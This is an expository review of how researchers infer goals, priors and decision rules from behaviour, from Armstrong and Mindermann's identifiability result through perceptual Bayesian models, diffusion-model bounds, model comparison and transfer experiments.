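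Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how a computer might learn what people want by watching them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they proved that neither more observation nor a preference for simpler explanations is enough. They model a person as a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. The observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so further observation adds nothing.

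Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

This is unsurprising, since such a planner looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the complexity of each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They considered three odd explanations of a policy:

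- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the policy anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that produces the policy must contain enough information to compute it, so even the simplest explanation can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. A few lines of code can turn that description into any of the three odd explanations, so all three are close to the simplest explanation possible.

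Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in an explanation and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer. The explanation that a person wants points and plans well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that they want to lose points and always choose the actions that serve that goal worst.

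These results require a "reasonable" programming language, in which such small operations need only short programs. Someone could design a language that represents the true explanation with a single symbol and makes every other explanation very long. The proofs also assume deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that their set-up can imitate random ones.

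The last step of their argument is a conjecture that the explanation most people would accept, with sensible goals and recognisable biases, is considerably more complex than the odd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, even though people from different cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

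People may still have goals, and some guesses about those goals may still be better than others. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. A psychologist makes assumptions of this kind in taking participants in the dot task to want points and not to plan backwards. These assumptions are very plausible, but they do not come from the choices and response times.

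Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept that some assumptions are necessary but argue that perfect optimality need not be one of them. A researcher can fix some parts of the model and estimate the others. For example, the researcher might fix the utilities and estimate how biased a doctor's beliefs are. If the researcher instead assumed perfect optimality and estimated only the utilities, the model would have to represent any such bias as a preference.

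### Designs that narrow the possibilities

Researchers can restrict a model by deriving the shape of the likelihood from a theory of sensory noise, by paying participants according to a known rule and assuming that they adopt it, or by taking additional measurements. These can come from a separate experiment, as in Ernst and Banks's study, or from other conditions of the same experiment that should share a parameter. For instance, a prior learned in one condition should still apply when only the payoffs change.

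Varying the noise is particularly useful because a prior has more influence on the estimate when the evidence is poor. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* tests this with data from people who estimated the orientation of visual patterns shown for different lengths of time. It compares loss functions that differ in how steeply they rise with the size of an error. With 2,000 trials at a single noise level, the best and worst of these fitted almost equally well, which made the prior hard to identify too. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* offers a proof that, under broad conditions, behaviour does identify the parts of such a model in principle, but adds that recovering them reliably often requires several noise levels.

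The orientation analysis is consistent with the trade-off between prior and loss because its loss functions depend only on the size of the error. If people may also mind errors about some orientations more than others, a change in the prior can offset that extra weighting at every noise level. Varying the noise also can't distinguish a person who expects "left" from one who wants it, since noisier dots would affect their choices in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change or measure either the prior or the reward.

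Any researcher can check parameter recovery by simulating data from a model with known parameters, fitting the model to those data, and comparing the estimates with the true values. Kira and colleagues simulated deciders with constant, falling and wavy bounds. Their method recovered all three shapes but slightly underestimated how much the time for seeing and responding varies. Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated 6,000 trials for each of three known cost curves and recovered the curves well, except in the first 100 milliseconds, which they left out of their results.

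Although a failed recovery reveals a serious problem, a successful one shows only that the method works for deciders like those simulated. In the test of the cost curves, the simulated deciders were optimal. If a real decider has a constant cost but lowers the bound out of habit, the cost estimated by the same method will still rise. Ostwald and colleagues also use model recovery, which simulates data from each of several rival models and checks whether the analysis picks the model that generated the data. This helps with such errors only if the rivals include the true process or something close to it.

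Acerbi and colleagues developed a way to find these problems before running an experiment. The researcher specifies a typical observer and a design, and then searches for other observers who would give nearly the same responses. The expected evidence against an alternative observer, measured on a logarithmic scale, is roughly

number of trials × average difference per trial,

where the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. If the average difference is 0.001, then 1,000 trials typically favour the true observer by a factor of less than three, and 10,000 trials by a factor of about 22,000. If it is zero, more trials are useless.

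Acerbi and colleagues tried to recover each observer's prior over durations from a task in which people see two flashes and click a mouse to reproduce the interval between them. With 500 simulated trials for short intervals and 500 for long ones, the recovered priors were considerably too narrow. Scatter in the clicks can come from noise in perception or in the timing of the hand, and the data could not separate the two. An error in the estimated perceptual noise also produces an error in the prior, because the fitted model has to keep roughly the same balance between perceptual noise and the prior.

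Using all 1,000 trials for one range of intervals helped only slightly. Feedback that made observers care mainly about near-exact answers made the recovered priors considerably worse. Measuring the noise in hand movements separately removed most of the problem, and this design had a 79% chance of being the most accurate of the four.

Acerbi and colleagues then applied the method to the expectation that objects move slowly, which researchers had inferred from judgments of speed at high and low contrast. The method recovered this prior quite well, even without assuming that people know how noisy their own vision is. However, Acerbi and colleagues modelled the task as estimating speeds, while the original participants had chosen the faster of two stimuli. The identifiability of such choice tasks was still largely unknown.

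Data can determine a single prior within a model even if the model is wrong. This model may be wrong, given the later results with fast motion at low contrast.

### Can these models be wrong?

In 2012 Bowers and Davis criticised Bayesian theories of the mind as unfalsifiable just-so stories. They argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utilities in many arbitrary ways to fit whatever data they obtain, so no result can count against the claim that people are optimal. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that this confuses a model with the general framework used to build it. A model makes particular assumptions, and an experiment can show that it is false. The Bayesian framework makes no predictions by itself, so they thought that scientists should judge it by how productive it is. The two sides also disagreed about how far a theory of the mind's purpose can ignore its mechanisms.

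Griffiths and colleagues are right that some optimal-policy models can fail. Ernst and Banks's weights could have been wrong, and the model with a constant cost of time did fail. But a model with a separate cost for every moment was unlikely to fail on the data used to set those costs. Whether Bowers and Davis's charge is fair therefore depends on how much of the model the researcher fixed before looking at the behaviour.

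If a model fails and the modeller repairs it by changing the prior, its fit to the old data should not count towards the framework's productivity, because the repaired model has not yet predicted anything. Wei and Stocker's revised model of orientation did more, because it accounted for more than the original bias. Researchers could test an inferred cost of time by keeping the estimated curve fixed, changing the payoffs or the waits between trials, and predicting the new bound. Drugowitsch and colleagues themselves call for experiments that hold the cost constant while changing other parts of the task.

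## Comparing the optimal policy with rival models

An optimal-policy model's risky prediction can come true even if the model is wrong about how people decide, because another process might produce the same behaviour. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model until researchers have fitted plausible rivals to the same data. The problem is worse for optimal policies than for most theories, since a heuristic that works well in a task will often produce much the same responses as the best policy.

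### The same average from a different process

In the earlier example, a person judges the height of a block with standard deviations of 3 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. The best estimate gives sight a weight of 0.64 and touch a weight of 0.36. Suppose a second person relies on sight alone on 64% of trials and on touch alone on the other 36%, never blending the two. If sight suggests 58 mm and touch suggests 52 mm, both people's answers average 55.8 mm. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that both used the optimal weights.

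Their answers differ in how much they vary. If sight and touch agree on average, the switcher's standard deviation is

√(0.64 × 3² + 0.36 × 4²) = 3.4 mm,

compared with 2.4 mm for the blender. When the two senses disagree by 6 mm, jumping between them adds further variation:

√(0.64 × 3² + 0.36 × 4² + 0.64 × 0.36 × 6²) = 4.5 mm.

The blender's figure stays at 2.4 mm. A histogram of the switcher's answers would still have only one peak, because the two clusters overlap. With a disagreement of 15 mm, the histogram would have two peaks.

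Even the difference in variation can't distinguish the two models if the researcher estimates the noise in each sense from these same trials. Someone with standard deviations of 4.2 mm for sight and 5.7 mm for touch who blends them optimally would have the same weights as before and a combined standard deviation of 3.4 mm. When the senses agree, the optimal model can therefore fit the responses of someone who switches between senses by overestimating the noise in each. Ernst and Banks avoided this problem by measuring the noise in each sense separately.

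Serwe, Drewing and Trommershäuser (2009), in *Combination of noisy directional visual and proprioceptive information*, found that a rival model explained people's judgments better than optimal weighting did. While people reached for a target, a robotic device pushed their finger for a twentieth of a second, and fifteen short lines around the fingertip gave a rough visual cue to the push's direction. On some trials the visual cue was wrong by 30 degrees. People's average judgments of the direction agreed with optimal weighting. But their judgments were less reliable with both cues than with one, and optimal weighting should have made them more reliable. A model in which people used one cue per trial, and used the more reliable cue more often, accounted for both results.

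The lines were an arbitrary symbol for the push, so people may have had less reason to combine the two than when they see and feel the same ridge. Switching is also not universal. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* tested for it in another task and estimated that people switched on only about 20% of trials.

### Scoring the models

Researchers usually compare models by their likelihoods. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the responses that people actually made, with its parameters set to the best values. Small differences add up quickly. If one model typically gives a probability of 70% to the choice a person made and another gives 71%, then over 1,000 choices the logarithms of their likelihoods differ by

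1,000 × ln(0.71/0.70) = 14.

The data are then more than a million times as probable under the second model, although it predicts each choice hardly any better.

Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, even when they only capture chance patterns, so most scores include a penalty for them. Two common ones are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

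Here k is the number of parameters, N the number of observations and L the likelihood, and lower scores are better. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. For BIC with 1,000 observations, the increase has to be more than about 3.5. Cross-validation needs no explicit penalty because the researcher fits each model to part of the data and scores it on the rest.

A score ranks only the models that the researcher included, and even the best of them may fit the data poorly. To check, the researcher can simulate responses from the top-ranked model and compare their whole distribution with the observed one, including slow answers and errors. Model recovery tests whether the scoring method can identify which model generated a set of simulated data. Neither check can reveal a process left out of the comparison if it produces nearly the same responses as the top-ranked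 model.

### Switching between expectation and evidence

Researchers who relied on averages also misjudged how people use prior expectations. Laquitaine and Gardner (2018), in *A Switching Observer for Human Perceptual Estimation*, asked people to report the direction in which a cloud of dots had moved. The display lasted 0.3 seconds, and 6%, 12% or 24% of the dots moved together. The directions had the same average throughout, but their standard deviation varied between blocks of trials, from 10 to 80 degrees. People could therefore learn a prior, and should have relied on it more when it was narrow or the motion was weak.

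The average and variability of participants' estimates, which are the usual measures, agreed very well with a Bayesian observer who multiplies the prior by the likelihood. However, such an observer's estimates should form one cluster between the direction on the screen and the average direction, and the participants' estimates formed two clusters, one near each of those directions. A second task, which varied the contrast of the image instead of the motion, gave similar results.

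Laquitaine and Gardner therefore proposed an observer who uses either the prior or the evidence on each trial. The probability of using the prior is

K_prior / (K_prior + K_evidence),

where each K measures how tightly concentrated that source of information is. If the prior is three times as concentrated as the evidence, the person reports the average direction on three-quarters of trials. This model explained the data better than the basic Bayesian observer and several more elaborate ones. Laquitaine and Gardner concluded that switching is a heuristic that comes close to optimal performance without ever combining the two sources.

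*Investigation of switching thresholds in the Switching Observer model* (Chan, 2023) fitted switching and Bayesian observers with eight parameters each to five of the twelve participants, so the advantage does not come from extra flexibility, at least in these versions. Chan found clear double peaks in one participant's estimates, but another's were so scattered that the two models hardly differed. A hybrid that behaves like the Bayesian observer on some trials and like the switching observer on others did best by a small margin. The small margin and sample make this weak evidence for the hybrid, but the results suggest that one model may not suit everyone.

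Two peaks in the estimates also have more than one possible cause. Qi and Gong (2022), in *Fractional neural sampling as a theory of spatiotemporal probabilistic computations*, simulated a network of neurons in which a patch of activity wanders and sometimes makes a long jump. The patch's position represents a direction of motion. The network's connections hold the prior and its input carries the evidence, so the patch spends most of its time near one or the other. If people report the direction the patch represents when the display ends, their estimates have two peaks, but the average and variance still match Bayesian inference. On this account, people report a sample from a process that can move between prior and evidence within a single display, rather than choosing one source of information.

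The position of the peaks matters as well as their number. In the direction-estimation task of *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, more than half of the distributions had two peaks, but the peaks typically lay on either side of the boundary between two categories of direction. This pattern looks more like people choosing a category first and then giving an estimate that fits it.

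### Fixed or falling bounds

Rival models can also be simpler than the optimal policy. When difficulty varies from trial to trial, the optimal bound falls with time, but psychologists had successfully fitted choices and response times with fixed bounds for decades. A model with a falling bound contains the fixed bound as a special case, so it always fits at least as well. A better fit therefore favours the falling bound only if the improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameters.

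Guy Hawkins and colleagues compared fixed and falling bounds in 2015, using data from humans and monkeys that several laboratories had collected in different tasks. Earlier studies had mostly tested falling bounds on one or two data sets. Across this larger collection, fixed bounds did better overall, although the result depended on the procedure. *Of monkeys and men*, a review that Hawkins co-wrote, reports that falling bounds were more likely after long practice and in tasks that delayed the reward for a quick correct answer. It shows four of the data sets as examples, two from monkeys and two from humans. The estimated bound fell markedly in one data set from each species. In the other two, it was almost flat, even though the model allowed it to fall.

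Monkeys typically practise far more than human volunteers, so an apparent species difference may be due to training. The effect of practice would make sense if deciders gradually learn the optimal policy. A delayed reward also gives them a reason to lower the bound over time, because deciding before the delay ends does not bring the reward any sooner. But these comparisons drew on existing experiments that differed in many ways, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

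Even if models with falling bounds clearly fit the data better, there would still be two possible accounts of what happens during a decision. The amount of evidence required might fall over time, or the bound might stay fixed while a growing "urgency" signal is added to the evidence. The two accounts predict very similar behaviour.

### A bound that only seemed to adapt

Comparing too few models can also lead researchers to infer an adaptive policy that people don't use. In 2020 Eliana Vassena and colleagues reported that people lower their bound when a choice is hard. Their 22 participants chose between two pairs of abstract images, each worth between 10 and 80 euro cents, and received the value of one image picked at random from the pair they chose. They had 750 milliseconds to answer and earned nothing if they were late. Vassena and colleagues argued that when the pairs are close in value,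 people do better to accept weaker evidence to be sure of answering in time. They fitted a diffusion model with one fixed bound for easy choices and another for hard ones, and the bound for hard choices was lower, as they had predicted.

Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, reanalysed the data and at first found the same thing. But response times simulated from the fitted model had a much longer tail of slow answers than people's did. They then made some modest changes to the analysis, such as allowing for lapses of attention and a preference for one side, and restoring the hardest choices, which the original analysis had left out. The fit improved, and the bound was still lower for hard choices. A researcher who relied on the fit score alone might have taken this as confirmation, but the predicted tail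 was still too long.

Ritz and colleagues then changed three assumptions and scored the results with the deviance information criterion, which, like AIC, penalises complexity. The original model gave both images in a pair equal weight, although participants had given the better one about five times as much weight as the other. Separate weights improved the score by 119 points. Letting the bound depend on the total value of the options, as well as the difference between them, improved it by about 100. Letting the bound fall during every trial improved it by about 1,200, by far the most. The model now predicted the right distribution of response times, and the bound was no longer lower for hard choices but, if anything, slightly higher.

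The falling bound explains much of the original result. Suppose the bound drops linearly from 1 at the start of a trial to 0 after one second, whatever the options are. If a person answers an easy choice after 0.5 seconds, the bound is then 0.5. A hard choice takes longer, say 0.6 seconds, and by then the bound is 0.4. A model with only fixed bounds can represent this difference only as a lower bound for hard choices.

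Vassena and colleagues had designed the pairs so that difficulty and total value were unrelated, but this held only if people weighed both images equally. Because people weighed them unequally, difficulty and total value were correlated, and some of the apparent effect of difficulty was an effect of total value.

The one remaining sign of control over the bound was that, in the best diffusion model, people seemed to lower it when the options were worth more in total. Ritz and colleagues compared that model with a leaky competing accumulator, in which each option has its own running total that leaks away and inhibits the other. In the accumulator, valuable options drive both totals up quickly, so people choose faster between two good pairs without adjusting anything. Its bound falls at the same rate on every trial, whatever the options are worth. The accumulator has eight parameters and the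 best diffusion model has fourteen, and the accumulator's BIC was lower by between 185 and 277 points. Only about 50 of those points come from having fewer parameters.

The most informative test was to simulate choices from this accumulator and fit the diffusion models to them. Fitting the model with fixed bounds gave lower bounds for hard choices, and fitting the best diffusion model gave lower bounds for more valuable options, although the accumulator had neither adjustment.

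This problem had not shown up in parameter recovery. Ritz and colleagues had found that their best diffusion model recovered its parameters accurately from simulated data.

Model recovery was more informative. It showed that the scoring favoured falling bounds even when a model with fixed bounds had generated the data. This bias was at most about a tenth of the difference in the real data, so it could not explain the whole result.

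The reanalysis covers a single experiment with 160 trials per person. Ritz and colleagues fitted the accumulator to the group as a whole, after removing differences in average speed between people, and they present it only to show that a model without control could explain the results. They also had a stake in the outcome, because one of them, Shenhav, had helped develop the theory of mental control that Vassena and colleagues were testing. The original study had used its account of the bound to argue that brain scans contradicted that theory.

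A further problem is that people can lower the bound for options close in value only if they already know roughly how large the difference is, which is what they are trying to work out. Lowering the bound over time requires only a sense of how long the decision has taken. It may also be the better policy, because a falling bound is optimal when there is a deadline. These choices could therefore still be adaptive, even though the data ruled out one adaptive account of them.

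### The wrong rule, or the right rule done badly

People who do worse than the optimal policy may be following a different rule, or they may be following the optimal one and making mistakes. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. Thirty people looked at four ellipses and reported whether one was a target. On average, targets tilted clockwise and the other ellipses anticlockwise. Some ellipses were long and thin, which made their tilt easier to see than that of the rounder ones.

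The optimal rule computes the evidence for a target at each location:

evidence = exp[2μx / (σ² + σ_ext²)],

where x is the tilt the person perceives, μ the average tilt of targets, σ the noise in perception and σ_ext the spread of the true tilts. The person should report a target if the average of the four values is greater than 1. Suppose targets always tilt by 5 degrees and the noise is also 5 degrees. An ellipse that seems to tilt 5 degrees clockwise then gives evidence of 7.4, and one that seems to tilt 5 degrees anticlockwise gives 0.14. One of the first kind and three of the second average 1.9, which means a 66% chance of a target. If the clockwise ellipse is thinner, so that its noise is only 3 degrees, the chance rises to more than 98%. A popular heuristic called the max rule reports a target whenever the largest clockwise tilt exceeds some cutoff. It treats these two displays as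 identical.

Stengård and van den Berg fitted 14 models. Seven were rules: the optimal one, a version that ignores differences in reliability, and five heuristics. The other seven were the same rules with random error added to the quantity on which the person bases the decision. To avoid favouring the optimal rule, they measured each person's perceptual noise in a separate task and used it to restrict the Bayesian models, but let the heuristics take whatever noise levels fitted best.

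People's sensitivity, which measures how well they distinguished displays with and without a target, was on average 18% below the optimum. When the ellipses appeared for only 67 milliseconds, the optimal rule with added error clearly outperformed all the others. When people could look for as long as they liked, it performed about as well as the max rule with added error, because all the ellipses in those trials were equally easy to read and the two rules then make nearly the same predictions. Only the displays that mixed thin and round ellipses could distinguish the two rules, so the experiment's design did more than the scoring method to settle which was better.

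The researchers also estimated how much performance was lost to each source of error. With brief displays, noise in perception accounted for 73% of the loss and errors in the computation for the other 27%. With unlimited time, nearly all of the loss came from the computation. The estimates of perceptual noise looked too high in one of the brief conditions, so the errors in the computation may have been larger there than estimated.

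In this analysis, "imprecise execution" includes applying the optimal rule with a mistaken belief about the task, because the data cannot distinguish that from random errors in calculation. Stengård and van den Berg simulated observers with several faults. Some had random noise in their calculations, and others consistently overestimated the spread of the tilts or the noise in their own perception. All the faults produced errors of roughly the same shape. The analysis is good evidence that people took reliability into account when they searched the brief displays, but it does not show that they know the statistics of the task and merely calculate carelessly.

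The same people may also use different rules under different conditions. Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022), in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, had 16 people sort panels of symbols into two classes on the basis of three features. With five seconds per panel, people weighed several features, much as the optimal rule requires. With one second, they relied mostly on a single feature. If the study had pooled the fast and slow trials, the best-fitting rule could easily have been one that nobody used in either condition.

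### Small networks as a benchmark

All of these comparisons depend on someone having thought of the right rival. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used a more open-ended approach. They studied tasks in which people or animals repeatedly choose between options and learn from the rewards. A standard model of such learning keeps an estimate of each option's value and updates it after every reward:

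new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

The researcher chooses the form of this equation and estimates the learning rate. A recurrent network also carries a few numbers from one trial to the next, but it learns from the data how each choice and reward should change them. It could learn the standard equation, one in which a reward has a larger effect when the person is unsure, or one that no psychologist has proposed.

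Networks with only one to four units often predicted the choices of individual humans and animals better than the standard models, including learning rules and Bayesian inference. They did about as well as much larger networks. The networks were tested on choices not used in training, so they were not just memorising chance patterns.

Suppose an optimal-policy model predicts 74% of a person's choices on new trials and a small network predicts 79%. The five-point gap shows that the person's behaviour contains a regular pattern that the optimal model misses, and gives a minimum for its size. The optimal model's score alone could not show this, because a poor score could also mean that the person chooses rather randomly. Some of the remaining 21% may be random, and some may be regular in ways that the network could not learn from the available data.

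The gap does not show what the pattern is. The person might learn by a very different rule, or might follow the optimal policy closely but also tend to repeat the last choice. In the second case, adding a single parameter for repetition to the optimal model could close most of the gap. Because such small networks carry so few numbers from trial to trial, researchers can plot how each outcome changes the network's preference and look for the pattern directly. Even if a network with two units predicts choices well, the brain need not have two corresponding parts, because many mechanisms could track the same two numbers. The network also doesn't explain why the person behaves this way. If the plot shows that rewards matter more when the person is unsure, a rational analysis might explain why that is a good way to learn.

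## Changing the task to see whether behaviour follows

Two models that predict the same responses in one task may predict different ones when the task changes. In the strongest behavioural test, a researcher therefore alters a reward, a prior or the quality of the evidence, derives the new optimal policy, and checks whether people adopt it without retraining.

### Memorised responses

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-optimal performance is necessary for Bayesian inference but only weak evidence of it. They described a process that learns by trial and error which response to make to each stimulus, and stores the results in a table. It combines cues almost optimally without anything like a Bayesian calculation. They proposed testing for transfer instead, by giving people a new task in a familiar environment,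 or a familiar task in a new one, and observing what they do before they can learn new responses.

An experiment in Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, shows the difference. People tried to catch a hidden octopus by moving a net left or right across a screen. Eight dots scattered around the octopus's position gave a rough idea of where it was. Each octopus also had a usual area, which people could learn because its true position appeared after every trial. The best guess is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the centre of the usual area, with

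weight of dots = σ_area² / (σ_area² + σ_dots²/8),

where σ_area is the standard deviation of the octopus's position and σ_dots that of the dots. For the octopus that roamed more widely, σ_area was 2.5% of the screen's width. If the dots have a standard deviation of 3%, their weight should be 0.85. If it is 6%, their weight should be 0.58.

Someone who knows the usual area and can judge how reliable the dots are can work out the right weight for the more widely scattered 6% dots the first time they see them. Someone who relies on a table of responses may have learned the right weight for the 3% dots, but would need feedback to learn the weight for the 6% dots.

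Payoffs allow a similar test. As Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, explain, decision theory treats the prior, the likelihood and the gains as separate elements, so a change in the gains alone can change the best rule. Suppose a faint signal is present on half of trials. The strength a person perceives averages 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both correct answers earn one point, the person should report a signal whenever the perceived strength exceeds 0.5. If a correct "present" now earns only half a point, the cutoff should rise to

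0.5 + ln 2 = 1.19.

A person who represents the elements separately can move to the new cutoff as soon as the experimenter announces the new payoff.

The same payoffs should shift responses less when the evidence is better. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, showed people the payoff for each answer before each stimulus, then signalled them to respond after a shorter or longer delay. People strongly favoured the better-paid answer when they had to respond early, and less when they had seen more evidence. This matches the prediction, but people could also produce the pattern by learning a separate bias for each delay, if the same payoffs and delays recur often enough.

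### Catching octopuses and coins

In the octopus experiment, 26 people completed three blocks of 300 trials with dots whose standard deviation was 0.6% or 3%. They correctly gave the more scattered dots less weight, but still far too much. The fourth block introduced dots with a standard deviation of 6%. People gave these slightly less weight than the 3% dots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

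On occasional trials without dots, the participants' guesses centred on nearly the right place and were about as spread out as the octopus's true positions. They had apparently learned the octopus's usual areas (the prior) but made too little use of them.

Kiryakova and colleagues then gave twelve new participants a hint that one octopus tended to stay in one area while the other moved around. This group gave significantly less weight to the 6% dots than to the 3% dots, although both weights were still too high. Feedback continued after the new dots appeared, so people could have learned some of this difference, but their weights did not change between the fourth and fifth blocks. In a third experiment, all three kinds of dots appeared from the start and people's weights were still far from optimal, so the unfamiliarity of the 6% dots was not the main reason for the errors.

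An earlier experiment by Sato and Kording, summarised by Kiryakova and colleagues, produced clearer transfer. People learned one prior with two kinds of evidence over 400 trials. The prior then became wider or narrower, and for 200 trials people saw it with only one of the two kinds. When the other kind returned, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight from before. A table with a separate entry for each combination of prior and evidence would not produce this change. But a cruder habit might, because someone who had learned during those 200 trials to trust all evidence more, or less, would also weight the returning evidence differently.

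To measure how much people transfer, Lin, Do and colleagues (*Are we really Bayesian?*, 2024) divided the change in each person's weight by the change that would be optimal given that person's own estimates of the prior and the evidence. For example, if the optimal weight falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but the person's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the transfer score is 0.5. Using each person's own estimates separates a failure to transfer from a mistaken idea of how reliable the evidence is.

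Their participants used dots representing splashes to work out where to catch a coin thrown into a pond. They learned two combinations of prior and evidence, then faced a new combination without seeing where the coin had landed. The average score was 0.59 for people who had learned the two combinations in separate blocks and 0.46 for those who had learned them mixed together, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups transferred some of what they had learned, but less than an ideal observer would.

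In a second experiment, one group trained with narrow and wide splashes and then saw medium ones, while another trained with narrow and medium splashes and then saw wide ones. People adjusted better when the new splashes lay within the range they had trained on, though neither group was optimal. This would be expected if people had learned a smooth relationship between scatter and weight, which is more useful for filling a gap between examples than for going beyond them. But Lin and colleagues point out that some theories of approximate Bayesian inference also predict good generalisation only within the range of past experience.

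### Reading the stopping rule off the screen

All these tasks ask people for an estimate or a choice. When people also decide how long to look, researchers normally have to fit a model to infer the bound, the amount of evidence at which people stop. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues largely avoided this by displaying the accumulated evidence.

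In the online task, a pigeon started in the middle of the screen and took a random step every 0.2 seconds, tending to drift towards one of two piles of seeds. The participant pressed a key to say which pile it was heading for. The pigeon's position was the running total of the evidence, so its distance from the middle when the participant decided was the bound. Each block lasted 600 steps, including one step to start each trial and any steps lost as a penalty, so more coins per block meant a higher reward rate. Each of three groups of 60 people did a different version of the task.

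The measurement still needs some correction. The pigeon keeps moving in the time it takes a person to press a key, so for each person and condition, the researchers chose the delay, from zero to four steps, at which the pigeon's position agreed most often with the person's answers. They then used the pigeon's position halfway through the last step before the decision. They also used simulations to correct for bias in the fastest decisions, where the measured bound depends more on the size of the pigeon's first steps than on the person's rule.

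When conditions stayed the same, people used nearly constant bounds, apart from some very fast guesses. The bounds fell only slightly with time. The measured bounds varied between trials about as much as those of simulated observers who used the same bound on every trial, so much of the variation probably came from the measurement.

For the first group, the penalty for an error then changed between blocks, while a correct answer always earned one coin. In the first block errors cost nothing, so quick guesses earned the most. In the second block an error cost four coins, so people had to be right more than 80% of the time to earn anything. The best bound was now about 0.4 of the distance from the middle to the edge, and people raised their bounds by a median of 0.08. In the third block the penalty was 30 steps instead of coins. Almost any bound then earned about the same, and people did not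 systematically change theirs. People with relatively high bounds in one block tended to have them in the next, so they seemed to adjust a personal level of caution rather than choose a new bound from scratch.

People also used higher bounds when a whole block was harder. If the pigeon's average step is half as long and equally variable, it has to travel twice as far from the middle to justify the same confidence. The bounds differed even for decisions that took the same amount of time, so people can't have used the same falling bound in both blocks.

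When easy and hard trials alternated unpredictably, people used the same bound for both. The researchers calculated that someone who could quickly recognise a trial's difficulty, and then keep to one fixed bound for each kind of trial, should use a higher bound on easy trials, because each step improves accuracy more on those trials. This standard is hard to meet, since people had to work out the difficulty from the pigeon's movements. Someone who cannot recognise the difficulty can still gain by lowering the bound as time passes, but these participants' bounds hardly fell. They probably lost little, because a wide range of bounds earned nearly as much as the best ones.

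In each trial, the third group saw a timer counting down to the moment when the pigeon's movements would become either more informative or less informative. People who are still undecided should generally require more evidence before deciding if better evidence is coming. If worse evidence is coming, people with a high bound should lower it, while those with a very low bound can benefit from watching a few more steps.

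For each person, the researchers calculated how strongly reward favoured raising or lowering the bound, and compared this with the measured change in the person's bound. The correlation was 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it worsened. Both correlations are weak, and part of each could be due to noise. If noise makes the estimate of a person's initial bound too low, both the recommended increase and the measured increase will be too large.

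A direct comparison better supports the claim that people adjusted their bounds within a trial. After the change, bounds were higher when the evidence had improved than when it had worsened. In blocks without a change, the bounds for late decisions showed no such difference between easy and hard trials. People also began trials with much the same bounds whether or not a change was coming.

Kalburge and colleagues interpret these results as satisficing, or settling for a bound that is good enough. This seems plausible, but the payment scheme may have encouraged it. Their paper describes the bonus in one place as proportional to the coins earned, and in another as a dollar for each block in which a person earned at least 80% of what the best bound would earn. Under the second scheme, a person already above 80% would not have received a larger bonus for improving.

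Making the evidence visible lets researchers study the stopping rule without having to estimate how well people see or remember. But it also removes much of what people do in the dot task, where they have to extract the evidence from noisy motion and keep track of it themselves. A participant here can answer when the pigeon reaches a certain place on the screen, which may be one reason the bounds were so constant. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would adjust the same way if they had to add up the evidence in their heads.

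### Hidden deadlines

Kira and colleagues tested adjustment in the dot task itself, where the evidence stays hidden, by cancelling some slow trials without warning people beforehand. They set a deadline on a random half of the trials, and chose the deadlines to cancel about 10% of trials if people continued as before. A cancelled trial looked much like one interrupted by a blink. People could learn that slow decisions now risked cancellation only by experiencing it, so the experiment tested adaptation rather than transfer in the strict sense.

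Three of the four participants sped up by 15–40% within the first session, after only 9 to 12 cancellations. Response times fell by about a third on trials with no coherent motion but by only 9% on trials with the strongest motion. This was a sensible way to save time, since looking longer doesn't improve accuracy when there is no direction to detect. Fewer than 5% of trials ended in cancellation. In simulations, three of the participants would have earned less if they had kept their old bounds.

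Each person's new bounds resembled their old ones. Kira and colleagues tried to reproduce the new bounds by stretching or shrinking the old ones in height and time, and a person's own old bound usually worked better than anyone else's. With four people this is only suggestive, but the resemblance would make sense if people adapt by changing one or two settings of an existing rule, which requires far less experience than finding a new shape.

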